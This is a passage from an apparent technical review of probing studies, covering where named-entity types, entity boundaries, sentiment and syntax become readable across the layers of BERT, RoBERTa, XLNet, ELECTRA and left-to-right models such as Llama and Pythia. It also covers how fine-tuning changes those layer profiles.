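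In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) replaced names with others of the same type in tasks other than entity recognition. They fine-tuned BERT separately for each task, tried up to 50 new names in each text, and recorded the best and worst results.

| Task | Names replaced | Original F-score | Worst names | Best names | Predictions that never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
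| Paraphrase detection | organisations | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar correction | people | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Coreference | people | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

The F-score for question answering hardly changed, falling from 82.0 to 81.9 with the worst of ten names. In one coreference example, changing "Chris Hill" to "Sam Rusnock" led the model to link him with Speaker Gingrich, another man in the text.

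*A Primer in BERTology* cites the coreference result as a sign that BERT does not "actually form a generic idea of named entities", despite its high probing scores. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Coreference requires telling one person from another, and a model could fail at this while recognising both as people. The 12.9% is also a strict count, since each text had 50 chances to change and was counted if one prediction changed. The experiment shows that the choice of name affects fine-tuned BERT's predictions when it shouldn't, but it doesn't test whether a layer of frozen BERT represents entity types.

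### Types in the middle layers of newer models

Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, predicted entity types and boundaries separately in seven frozen models that read from left to right. To predict types, they trained a probe with one hidden layer on the vectors of a single layer. To find boundaries, they trained a second probe on the attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to another position's vector. They combined the two predictions. The table gives the layer they selected for types and the F1 of the combined system in three of the models. OntoNotes has more types than CoNLL 2003, including events and works of art.

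| Model | Layers | Type layer, CoNLL | F1, CoNLL | Type layer, OntoNotes | F1, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 36 | 85.1 | 30 | 79.3 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 28 | 12 | 83.7 | 16 | 76.7 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) | 32 | 22 | 83.9 | 19 | 78.9 |

Across the seven models and two datasets, 12 of the 14 selected layers lie between halfway and three quarters of the way up the model. In GPT-2 XL, lower layers predicted entity type clearly less well. The boundary probe used attention weights from every layer at once, so it has no single best layer.

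Finding a name's boundaries caused more errors than identifying its type. On OntoNotes, the type probe on GPT-2 XL reached an F1 of 92.7 when Popovič and Färber supplied the correct boundaries, while the boundary probe reached 83.9. On WNUT 2017, a dataset of new and emerging names, the figures were 61.1 and 39.8.

The two problems also affect each other in a model that reads from left to right. When the model reaches "York" in "New York Film Festival", it has read only the name of a place, so a probe on that word will probably miss the event. Popovič and Färber therefore gave the whole name the type predicted at its last word. This doesn't help when the words that determine the type come after the name. In "Harry Potter is a book title", the probe labelled "Harry Potter" as a person, but it correctly labelled a second mention at the end of the next sentence as a work of art. BERT's vectors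 for the first mention could also include information from the later words.

In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) compared vectors directly instead of training a type classifier on each layer. They took 20 mentions of each of 20 detailed types, such as drugs and diseases, and measured how similar the vectors of two mentions were. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a pair of the same type is more similar than a pair of different types, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 416 vector sources was in the attention component of block 17, with an AUC of 0.78, and the top layers did worse. The best sources in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 7B reached only 0.60 and 0.56, too close to guessing for their positions to mean much.

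Information about which particular entity a name refers to may be readable at earlier layers than its type. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found that mentions of the country Georgia and the US state Georgia were mixed at layer 0 of Llama 2 7B but clearly separate at layer 8. Across many entities, a linear probe did best at about layers 6 to 8 of 32. Two features of the method may help explain why identity peaks before type, even though knowing which Georgia a text means also settles its type. The probe chose among entities from its training data, while a type probe must also handle new names. The model was also given each sentence twice and the probe used the second mention, so the vectors could include information from words that originally came after the name.

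### Boundaries in the first layers

Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, probed boundaries without types. Their probe, also called ToMMeR, has fewer than 300,000 parameters and scores every span of up to 25 word pieces as a possible name. It first measures how well two pieces match:

*m*(*i*, *j*) = cos(*Qh*ᵢ, *Kh*ⱼ)

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the pieces' vectors at one layer, and *Q* and *K* are learned matrices. A logistic classifier combines five scores: the match between the first and last pieces, the strongest and weakest matches of the later pieces with the last one, a learned score for the last piece, and another for the piece after it. Morand and colleagues trained the probe on names that GPT-3.5 had marked in varied text.

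In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, ToMMeR came close to its best score after the first transformer layer, stayed level through the middle layers and dropped at the last one. A probe at one of the lower layers found 92.6% of the names in 13 datasets. Only 23.2% of the spans it marked were names in those datasets, mainly because the datasets label few kinds of entity. Morand and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge marked spans from two datasets, corrected its judgements with human ratings, and estimated that about 89% of these spans were real entities.

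Entity boundaries also depend on the annotation rules. ToMMeR found only 42% of the mentions in ACE 2005, where annotators marked "the president" instead of "president" and included pronouns.

Morand and colleagues also added a classifier for entity types, keeping the language models frozen. RoBERTa-base then reached an F1 of 87.3 on CoNLL 2003 and 85.4 on OntoNotes, compared with 85.0 and 80.0 for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. On NCBI, a dataset of disease names, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82.1 and RoBERTa-base 74.8. The older models can use the words on both sides of a name, which may help with ordinary names, while larger models may have learned more about specialised ones.

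Boundaries therefore seem to become readable in the first layers and types nearer the middle, but differences between the probes could produce this gap. ToMMeR compares the vectors of several word pieces and also uses the piece after the name, so it can combine some of the information itself. Popovič and Färber's type probe uses one vector at a time, so it depends on the model having already added the context to that vector. None of these studies tracked boundaries and types separately through the layers of one model with the same kind of probe.

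Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing the boundaries of names with their types, because they used a linear probe for both short phrases and names. Name scores peak at a higher layer than phrase scores in five of the six models. In the four-layer LSTM, phrase scores fall from 89.8 at layer 1 to 85.1 at layer 4, while name scores rise from 81.0 to 82.1. In BERT the two peaks are only two or three layers apart. Short phrases are an imperfect substitute for the boundaries of names, since most phrases are not names and the probe also had to label the kind of phrase. The scores support the view that boundaries peak earlier than types, but they do not reliably show how many layers separate the two in BERT.

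## Sentiment in words and in whole sentences

A probe can often judge sentiment from individual words without their context, as it can the type of a name. For example, a review that contains "wonderful" is usually favourable. But sentiment labels apply to a whole sentence or review, so the researcher usually has to combine the word vectors into one, a step called pooling. Changing the pooling method can change the best-performing layer from one at the top of the network to one at the bottom.

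### Turning word vectors into one judgement

To represent a whole sentence, researchers use the opening marker's vector, the average of the word vectors or, sometimes, the last word's vector. These can give different results for a sentence like "This film is not good", which is unfavourable even though "good" is a favourable word. The invented numbers below show the sentiment that a linear probe might read from each vector, with positive numbers for favourable.

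| Layer | This | film | is | not | good | Average | Last word | Opening marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The average gives the right answer from layer 4, but the last word and the marker give it only at layer 9. The marker starts at 0 because its layer 0 vector is the same for every sentence.

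Averaging the vectors and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as scoring each word and averaging the scores. If the word vectors are fixed, such a probe cannot handle negation. To get "This film is good" and "This film is bad" right, it must score "good" above "bad". It will then wrongly score "This film is not good" above "This film is not bad". A probe that gets all four sentences right needs vectors that depend on context. Most reviews are easier than this, so a probe on averaged vectors can score well at layer 0, leaving little room for improvement at higher layers.

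### Pooling and the best layer in BERT and RoBERTa

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of 25 frozen models, including BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. They counted how often the best layer fell in each third of the network.

| Sentence vector | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
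| Opening marker | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |

The rows cover slightly different tasks. The averages come only from classifying single texts, while the marker results include tasks such as comparing two sentences. One of the four classification datasets is SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The others cover news topics, emotions and banking requests. A few key words may be enough to identify a text's topic more often than its sentiment.

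In the encoders trained mainly on BERT's fill-in task, the best layer with averaging was in the lowest third in 53.6% of 56 runs. In 87.5% of the runs, some layer in the lowest third scored within a point of the best. When Batra and colleagues compared the two methods on the same model, dataset and probe, averaging gave the better classification score 96.3% of the time, by 8.3 points on average, so these early peaks are not a sign that averaging works badly.

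Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, found a similar advantage for averaging the token vectors. They trained logistic regression, a linear probe, on frozen BERT and expressed each score as a percentage of the best result that any model in their comparison reached on the task. For text classification, averaging scored 95.4 across the layers and the opening marker scored 90.7. A plain average of GloVe vectors, which ignore context, scored 92.8, so the marker at a typical layer of BERT did worse than that. The marker's scores generally rose towards the top layers.

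*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) also reports that averaging consistently beat the marker in BERT and RoBERTa, though the tasks were ones such as detecting swapped words. A late peak for the marker may therefore reflect when it has collected information from the words, as in Jawahar and colleagues' word content task.

### Probes in curved space

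Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, avoided pooling the vectors by letting every word vote. They also replaced the flat space of the structural probe with a hyperbolic one, the Poincaré ball. All its points lie inside a ball of radius 1, but distances stretch towards the edge. A point that looks *r* away from the centre on an ordinary ruler is actually this far away:

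distance from the centre = ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

This gives distances of 1.1 for *r* = 0.5, 2.9 for *r* = 0.9 and 5.3 for *r* = 0.99, and the edge is infinitely far away. The ball suits trees because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a full tree grows with its depth.

The probe uses one matrix to shrink BERT's vectors, a fixed function to place them in the ball, and a second matrix to move them within it. For sentiment, Chen and colleagues added a positive and a negative reference point, *c*₊ and *c*₋. If *q*ᵢ is the position of word *i*, the sentence is positive when this sum is above zero:

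Σᵢ [distance(*q*ᵢ, *c*₋) − distance(*q*ᵢ, *c*₊)]

The probe was trained on about 8,500 film-review sentences, half labelled positive and half negative. In BERT-base, sentiment accuracy peaked at about layer 9, whereas the same kind of probe recovered dependency trees best at about layer 7. The table gives sentiment accuracy for two layers, with the probe's reference points either learned or fixed.

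| BERT-base layer | Reference points | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | learned | 81.7 | 84.9 |
| 9 | fixed | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| 10 | learned | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| 10 | fixed | 79.1 | 84.5 |

With GloVe vectors, the flat probe scored 75.9% and the hyperbolic one 76.7%. Guessing gets about 50%, so fixed word vectors already account for roughly three quarters of the hyperbolic probe's improvement over guessing. With 1,067 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is uncertain which of layers 9 and 10 scores higher.

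When the reference points are fixed, the flat probe scores 3 to 4 points lower, while the hyperbolic probe scores almost the same. Chen and colleagues say this strongly suggests that BERT encodes sentiment in a special geometry. But the difference may be partly due to scale. By their definitions, the fixed points are 4 units apart in hyperbolic space but only 2 in flat space, and that distance limits how much any one word can affect the prediction. A flat probe that learns its reference points can move them further apart.

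The hyperbolic probe recovered more dependency links than the flat one from BERT-base's layer 7 (83.7% against 79.8%) and from BERT-large's layer 16 (85.9% against 81.7%). In BERT-large, the best layer moved from 15 to 16. The gains were larger for long sentences. On ELMo's layer 0, which has no context, the hyperbolic probe did slightly worse (25.8% against 26.8%), so it isn't simply a stronger parser. But Hall Maudslay and colleagues also recovered more links in most languages by changing only the training loss and keeping flat distances. A better score is therefore not enough to show that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it is.

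The individual votes are informative because the probe learned them from sentence labels alone. The hyperbolic probe's most positive words include "lively", "wonderful" and "splendid", while the flat probe's include "latch", "testify" and "birth". Changing "This is a good movie" to "This is not a good movie" moved all the words, even neutral ones, towards the negative point. The probe failed on the double negation in "I do not mean that movie is not good". These are single examples, but they show how averaging could benefit from context even when only one word carries obvious sentiment.

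### How firmly the upper layers hold sentiment

Chen and colleagues see the two peaks as evidence that syntax serves as a scaffold for meaning. The order of the peaks fits that view but doesn't show that BERT uses the syntax tree to work out sentiment. The two tasks also use different datasets and scores.

*Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (Wu, Liu and Potts, 2021) seems to contradict the late peak. Wu, Liu and Potts classified reviews as positive, negative or neutral from the opening marker in frozen BERT-base, and got the best result at layer 2. But they had first replaced each word with an unrelated one, using the same substitute throughout the dataset. "Worst" became "engaging", for example, so the classifier had to learn that "engaging" signalled a negative review. This favours layers from which a probe can easily identify words, much as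 Hewitt and Liang's control task does, so the result is little evidence of where BERT represents the sentiment of normal text.

*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) and *FinBERT* (2019) both got their best sentiment results from BERT's top layer. But both trained BERT's weights, so a classifier on a higher layer had more layers to train, which may explain the better results.

For BERT-base, the claim that sentiment is in the upper layers rests mainly on one dataset with a peak near layer 9, and on probes of a marker that needs several layers to collect any information. Averaging often gives an early peak instead. None of these studies of frozen BERT balances its test sentences, for instance with equal numbers of "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", to prevent a probe from getting the answer from the words alone. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that much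 of the sentiment is readable from layer 0 and that context adds several points by layer 9 or 10.

The case is weaker for RoBERTa and ELMo. Batra and colleagues report RoBERTa-base results only within group averages. But Hewitt and colleagues found that the model's sentiment profile hardly changed when the probe also had layer 0, so a loss of word identity in the upper layers does not explain the profile's shape. None of the studies in this section reports sentiment scores for ELMo's individual layers.

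### A single direction for sentiment

In models that read from left to right, researchers have gone further and tested whether the model uses the sentiment that a probe finds. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. They filled templates such as "I thought this movie was ___" with positive or negative adjectives and looked for one direction that separated the two groups at each layer. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

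*v* = average vector of the positive adjectives − average vector of the negative adjectives

The dot product of *v* with any word's vector then measures that word's sentiment. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, *v* and the direction found by a linear probe were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.99. Even the two least similar methods gave directions with a cosine of 0.73, while random directions had cosines close to 0.

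The measure responds to context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" score negative at layer 1 and positive by layer 10. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign changed every time with the linear probe's direction and in 89% of cases with the difference of averages.

For the causal test, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative film reviews that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had classified correctly. They ran one review through the model and, at one layer, replaced the amount of sentiment along the direction with the amount from the other review, leaving the rest of the vectors unchanged.

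| How the direction was found | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|
| Trained to change the model's predictions | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0.6% |

The linear probe's direction clearly affects the model's predictions, but a direction trained to change them reverses three times as many. The direction that best separates the labels is therefore not the one that most influences the output. Of the directions learned from the templates, those from layers near the middle of the network transferred best to real reviews.

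Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, places the effect of context later in the network. He swapped activations between inputs and found that the first four of GPT-2's 12 layers detect the sentiment of individual words, largely independently of context, and that negation and sarcasm take effect mainly in the last four. Both results can be true, because a middle layer can have the direction that transfers best between datasets even if negation takes effect mainly in later layers.

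### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also found that the models gather sentiment at neutral words and punctuation marks. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model short stories in which, for example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, then asked how John feels about an invitation. Changing the information at the words in phrases like "John hates parties" reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and changing it only at the commas after the phrases reduced it by 37%. When they ended the phrases with full stops and added 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each, changing the information at the full stops had 15% more effect than changing it at the phrases.

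The same thing happens in real film reviews. The reviews tested all had at least one comma and had been classified correctly by the model, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop.

In these left-to-right models, a comma is a useful place to store a summary of the phrase before it, because each position can use only itself and the text before it. Tigges and colleagues compare this to BERT's opening [CLS] marker, but they did not test BERT, where every position can use the whole sentence.

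### Early and middle peaks in newer models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, tried six pooling methods and twelve kinds of classifier on three frozen Llama models. The table gives their best results on SST-2, with layer numbers as reported.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, any pooling | Accuracy | Best layer, last token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
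| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10 | 94.50 | 8 | 93.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 5 | 95.94 | 13 | 95.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 3 | 96.05 | 14 | 95.33 |

They conclude that sentiment is most concentrated in the middle layers. The last-token results fit this, but the two larger models score best at much lower layers, with the average, maximum and minimum of the word vectors joined end to end. In the 8B model, this pooling scored 95.99% at layer 14, which differs from its layer 3 score by one sentence in a test set of 1,821.

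Pooling probably also explains a sharper conflict between two studies of emotions such as joy and anger. For Llama 3.2 3B, Di Palma and colleagues report 82% accuracy at layers 0 and 1 when they pooled all the words. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found only chance accuracy at layer 0 of the same model and a peak at layer 14. It attributes the chance result to layer 0 not combining information from across the text, which is true of any single position but not of a pooled vector.

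Context can still add a lot. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained linear sentiment probes on four diffusion language models, which generate text by revising many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Probes on layer 0 already reached between 80.9% and 88.5% accuracy. In Dream, which has 28 layers, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.2% at layer 17. In the much smaller MDLM, it rose only from 80.9% to 84.7%, at layer 8 of 12.

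*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trains the probe to weight both the tokens and the layers instead of choosing a pooling method in advance. On a frozen Llama 3.2 3B, this consistently beat fixed pooling at classifying sentiment and emotion. Because the probe combines several layers, its higher score does not show that any single layer holds sentiment.

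## RoBERTa and other encoders before and after fine-tuning

BERT's layer profiles could come from its architecture or its training. Comparing models of the same size but with different training helps separate the two. Fine-tuning also helps, because it changes a model's weights but keeps its architecture.

### Three encoders with different training tasks

Fayyaz and colleagues probed the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet is trained to predict the words of a sentence in random order, so it learns to use context from both sides. ELECTRA is trained alongside a second network that fills in masked words, and learns to detect which words that network replaced. For every layer, Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression, which is higher when a probe can extract the labels more easily. The table gives the best layer for each task, with its compression in brackets, and the centre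 of gravity calculated from their scores for all 13 layers.

| Task | BERT, best layer | XLNet, best layer | ELECTRA, best layer | Centre: BERT | Centre: XLNet | Centre: ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (15.25) | 6 (14.13) | 8 (16.15) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Named entities | 9 (16.87) | 4 (15.46) | 6 (16.88) | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Semantic roles | 7 (13.94) | 4 (13.32) | 7 (14.44) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
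| Coreference | 9 (4.58) | 9 (3.97) | 10 (5.88) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Relations | 9 (3.04) | 10 (2.97) | 8 (3.37) | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. XLNet's centre of gravity is the lowest on all five tasks, which is fairly solid evidence for the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because ELECTRA's centre is at most 0.3 layers above BERT's, and for named entities both its centre and its best layer are lower than BERT's.

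The centres lie close together partly because they are calculated from each layer's total compression, including what layer 0 already provides. If every layer had the same compression, the centre would be 6. The models differ more in their top layers. From the best layer to layer 12, compression on dependencies falls by 27% in BERT, 49% in XLNet and 16% in ELECTRA.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task causes these differences. BERT and XLNet have to predict a particular word at the top layer, which may displace other information, while ELECTRA's task keeps context useful through the last layer. This could explain why ELECTRA's top layers do well on dependencies, but not why XLNet differs from BERT, since both predict words. XLNet's architecture also differs from BERT's, so its profile may not come from training alone.

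Fayyaz and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged each frozen layer's word vectors and trained a classifier on the averages for MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The most useful layers were shallow in XLNet, intermediate in BERT and deep in ELECTRA. They report consistent results for sentiment on SST-2.

### Why mixing weights can point to the wrong layer

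Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately because they distrust mixing weights. A layer's contribution to the mixture depends on its weight multiplied by the norm (length) of its vector, whereas Tenney and colleagues interpreted a larger weight alone as evidence that a layer contains more information about a task.

Suppose a word's vector has length 1 at layer 0 and length 10 at layer 1, and the probe works best when layer 1 contributes twice as much as layer 0. Since the weights must sum to one, they have to be 5/6 and 1/6:

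| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 1 | 10 | |
| Mixing weight | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Contribution (weight × length) | 0.83 | 1.67 | |
| Mixing weight if both vectors had length 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Layer 0 has five times the weight of layer 1 but contributes half as much to the mixture. If a researcher first rescales both vectors to length 1, the probe receives exactly the same mixture when the weights become 1/3 and 2/3 and the overall scale γ rises from 1 to 2.5. The probe's score stays the same, but its centre of gravity moves from near layer 0 to nearer layer 1.

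XLNet's layer 0 vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, found large weights on layer 0 in a coreference task and concluded that the model relied heavily on that layer. Fayyaz and colleagues reply that the probe probably gave layer 0 large weights to compensate for its short vectors.

Another result from Toshniwal and colleagues supports this reply. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average of the layers, XLNet's score fell by only 0.1 points on average. A plain average makes layer 0's contribution very small, so the score should have fallen further if the probe depended on that layer.

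The problem is less serious for BERT, whose vectors have similar lengths at every layer, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences in length could affect the weights. The problem doesn't directly affect the expected layer, which Tenney and colleagues calculated from gains in F1.

### What the layers of RoBERTa show

RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but different training, so comparing them should be a good test of whether architecture or training determines which layers hold which information. The evidence suggests that syntax becomes easy to read at lower layers in RoBERTa than in BERT. Hewitt and colleagues found with linear probes that layer 4 of RoBERTa-base is the best single layer for both parts of speech and dependency labels. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) selected layer 3 for both tasks on an English treebank.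 In the linear probes on BERT-base by Liu, Gardner and colleagues, part-of-speech tagging peaked at layer 6 and dependency labeling at layer 8.

But these studies used different data and different probe inputs. For dependency labels, Hewitt and colleagues' probe received only one word's vector, while Liu, Gardner and colleagues' probe received the vectors of both linked words. The apparent shift of two to five layers may come partly from these differences.

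Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, used the same linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to predict parts of speech, short phrases and semantic tags, which label the kind of meaning a word has. They show the results for individual layers as graphs and give scores for probes that use all 13 layers at once. These scores are almost identical across the pretrained models, with tagging accuracy at 96.2% for BERT, 96.3% for RoBERTa and 96.4% for XLNet.

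They then ranked the 9,984 numbers in a word's 13 vectors by how much the tagging probe relied on them. In pretrained RoBERTa, a probe using only the top 5% reached 96.7%, and one using only the bottom 5% still reached 95.3%. Information about parts of speech is therefore highly redundant, and knowing which layer is best is little help in finding where that information is absent.

How well a probe does on whole-sentence tasks with RoBERTa depends heavily on pooling. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, by Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, tested three of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. On the clause order task, RoBERTa did much worse than BERT when the probe read the opening marker, but it did best of the three models tested when the probe read an average of the word vectors. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the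 weak marker to RoBERTa's lack of next-sentence prediction, the training task that encouraged BERT to collect information there. This is one of the clearer cases where a difference between the two models comes from training rather than architecture.

*MoLEx* (2025) reports that RoBERTa's top layer does particularly well on almost all of the paper's probes. It also says its results agree with the usual summary of BERT, in which the later layers hold meaning. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a layer that does well on nearly every probe doesn't specialise in meaning.

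There is much less layer-wise evidence for RoBERTa than for BERT. Hewitt and colleagues cover parts of speech, dependency labels, entities and sentiment, and Durrani and colleagues add short phrases and semantic tags. Neither study probes semantic roles or coreference, so neither can test whether RoBERTa follows the full pipeline order. Both used the 12-layer model, so they don't show whether the same information is spread over more layers in the 24-layer version.

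Hewitt and colleagues also compare sentiment across ELMo's layers, which few studies do. Beyond what layer 0 provides, layer 1 adds 0.17 bits of usable information about sentiment and layer 2 adds 0.13. This is further evidence against the idea that ELMo's upper layer specialises in meaning.

### Fine-tuning BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, dependency parsing, and SQuAD, in which the model picks out the part of a passage that answers a question. They then froze each model and applied edge probing. The table gives the F1 before fine-tuning, the change afterwards, and, for comparison, the score of a probe on layer 0 alone.

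| Probing task | Before | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Layer 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 |
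| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 |

Most of the changes are small, and many are within the 0.7-point variation between fine-tuning runs. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget linguistic information. But each score covers the whole model, so a probe could still find information in the lower layers that the top layers have lost.

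To see which layers fine-tuning changed, they computed how similar 5,000 words were to one another in each layer before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the words kept the same arrangement. On Wikipedia sentences, the second-highest layer still had a correlation of 0.84 after fine-tuning on MNLI. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the layers up to layer 7 only a little and those above it much more. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards, and the structural probe began to recover trees better from layer 5.

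Freezing BERT's lower layers during fine-tuning didn't reduce its accuracy on MNLI much unless the last two layers were also frozen. Performance on SQuAD fell when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance began to fall with fewer layers frozen. Parsing needed the deepest changes even though BERT already represents a lot of syntax before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a full tree takes more layers than the other tasks.

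The size of the change also depends on the input text. Models fine-tuned on MNLI or SQuAD represented examples from those datasets quite differently from the original BERT, but their representations of Wikipedia sentences changed much less. A probe trained on ordinary text may therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changes how a model processes examples from the task it was fine-tuned on.

### Larger losses in RoBERTa and XLNet

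Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks with identical settings. In BERT, probes on layers up to layer 9 usually did as well as before fine-tuning, which agrees with Merchant and colleagues. In RoBERTa and XLNet, scores began to fall at about layer 5. The worst drops in accuracy were more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

Durrani and colleagues' findings differ less from those of Merchant and colleagues than they seem to. Merchant and colleagues tested only BERT, and their edge probes gave one score per model. Durrani and colleagues' results for RoBERTa look similar when a probe has access to all the layers. After fine-tuning on sentiment, the best 5% of RoBERTa's neurons gave a tagging accuracy of 95.6%, about a point lower than before. The accuracy from the worst 5% fell from 95.3% to 60.4%, whereas in BERT it hardly changed, from 94.9% to 94.2%.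 Fine-tuning therefore removed much of the redundancy in RoBERTa without removing the information from the network as a whole.

Mosbach and colleagues also found larger losses in probe accuracy for RoBERTa than for BERT. The table shows the percentage-point change in the accuracy of linear probes on averaged word vectors after fine-tuning on SST-2.

| Probing task | BERT, layers 0–6 | BERT, layers 7–12 | RoBERTa, layers 0–6 | RoBERTa, layers 7–12 |
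|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | −0.37 | −3.24 | −0.23 | −4.87 |
| Clause order | −0.48 | −0.85 | −0.18 | −3.83 |
| Odd word | −0.30 | −1.09 | −0.46 | −3.61 |

The lower half of RoBERTa barely changes here, whereas Durrani and colleagues report losses from layer 5 onward. Averaging layers 0 to 6 could hide a loss confined to layers 5 and 6. The tasks also differ, since Durrani and colleagues tested individual words.

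Fine-tuning can also reduce the linguistic information that probes recover from BERT's lower layers. Durrani and colleagues note that MNLI is an exception, with BERT's probing scores starting to fall somewhere between layers 5 and 7. Fayyaz and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and measured compression, which can show such losses before accuracy does. Compression for dependencies fell at every layer above layer 0, including from 12.75 to 12.12 at layer 4 and from 15.25 to 13.61 at layer 8.

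Fine-tuning XLNet on MNLI cut the top layer's compression for dependencies from 7.26 to 3.08, but raised compression for named entities at layers 4 to 9, for example from 14.20 to 15.13 at layer 8. Fine-tuning can therefore make a property harder to extract at one layer and easier at another.

The upper layers kept more linguistic information after fine-tuning on paraphrase detection, sentence similarity and RTE (a small dataset for the same kind of problem as MNLI) than after fine-tuning on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because some tasks depend more on linguistic information. However, the first three datasets are also much smaller. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, while SST-2 has 67,000 and MNLI has about 400,000. With identical settings, a larger dataset means more weight updates, which could explain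 the greater losses on its own.

Durrani and colleagues also removed layers to test how much the models depend on the lower half. Removing the bottom six layers reduced accuracy on MNLI from 86.4% to 61.6% for RoBERTa and from 84.0% to 78.4% for BERT. RoBERTa still scored 84.4% without its top six. Durrani and colleagues link RoBERTa's larger drop to the linguistic information in its lower layers. But removing those layers also removes everything else they compute and gives the upper layers unfamiliar input, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of losing linguistic information.

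### Lost, moved or harder to read

Mosbach and colleagues note that a lower probing score after fine-tuning may mean that the information is lost or only that a linear probe can no longer extract it.

A probe trained before fine-tuning can be applied to the fine-tuned model and compared with a newly trained one. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the layer still has the information but represents it differently. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) made this comparison for the semantic classes of words in BERT. Fine-tuning affected the top layers most, especially when measured with the old probes. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, new probes on layer 11 scored 0.735, which was 0.100 lower than before. Fine-tuning therefore changed how BERT represented some of the information and made some of it harder to extract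 even with a new probe.

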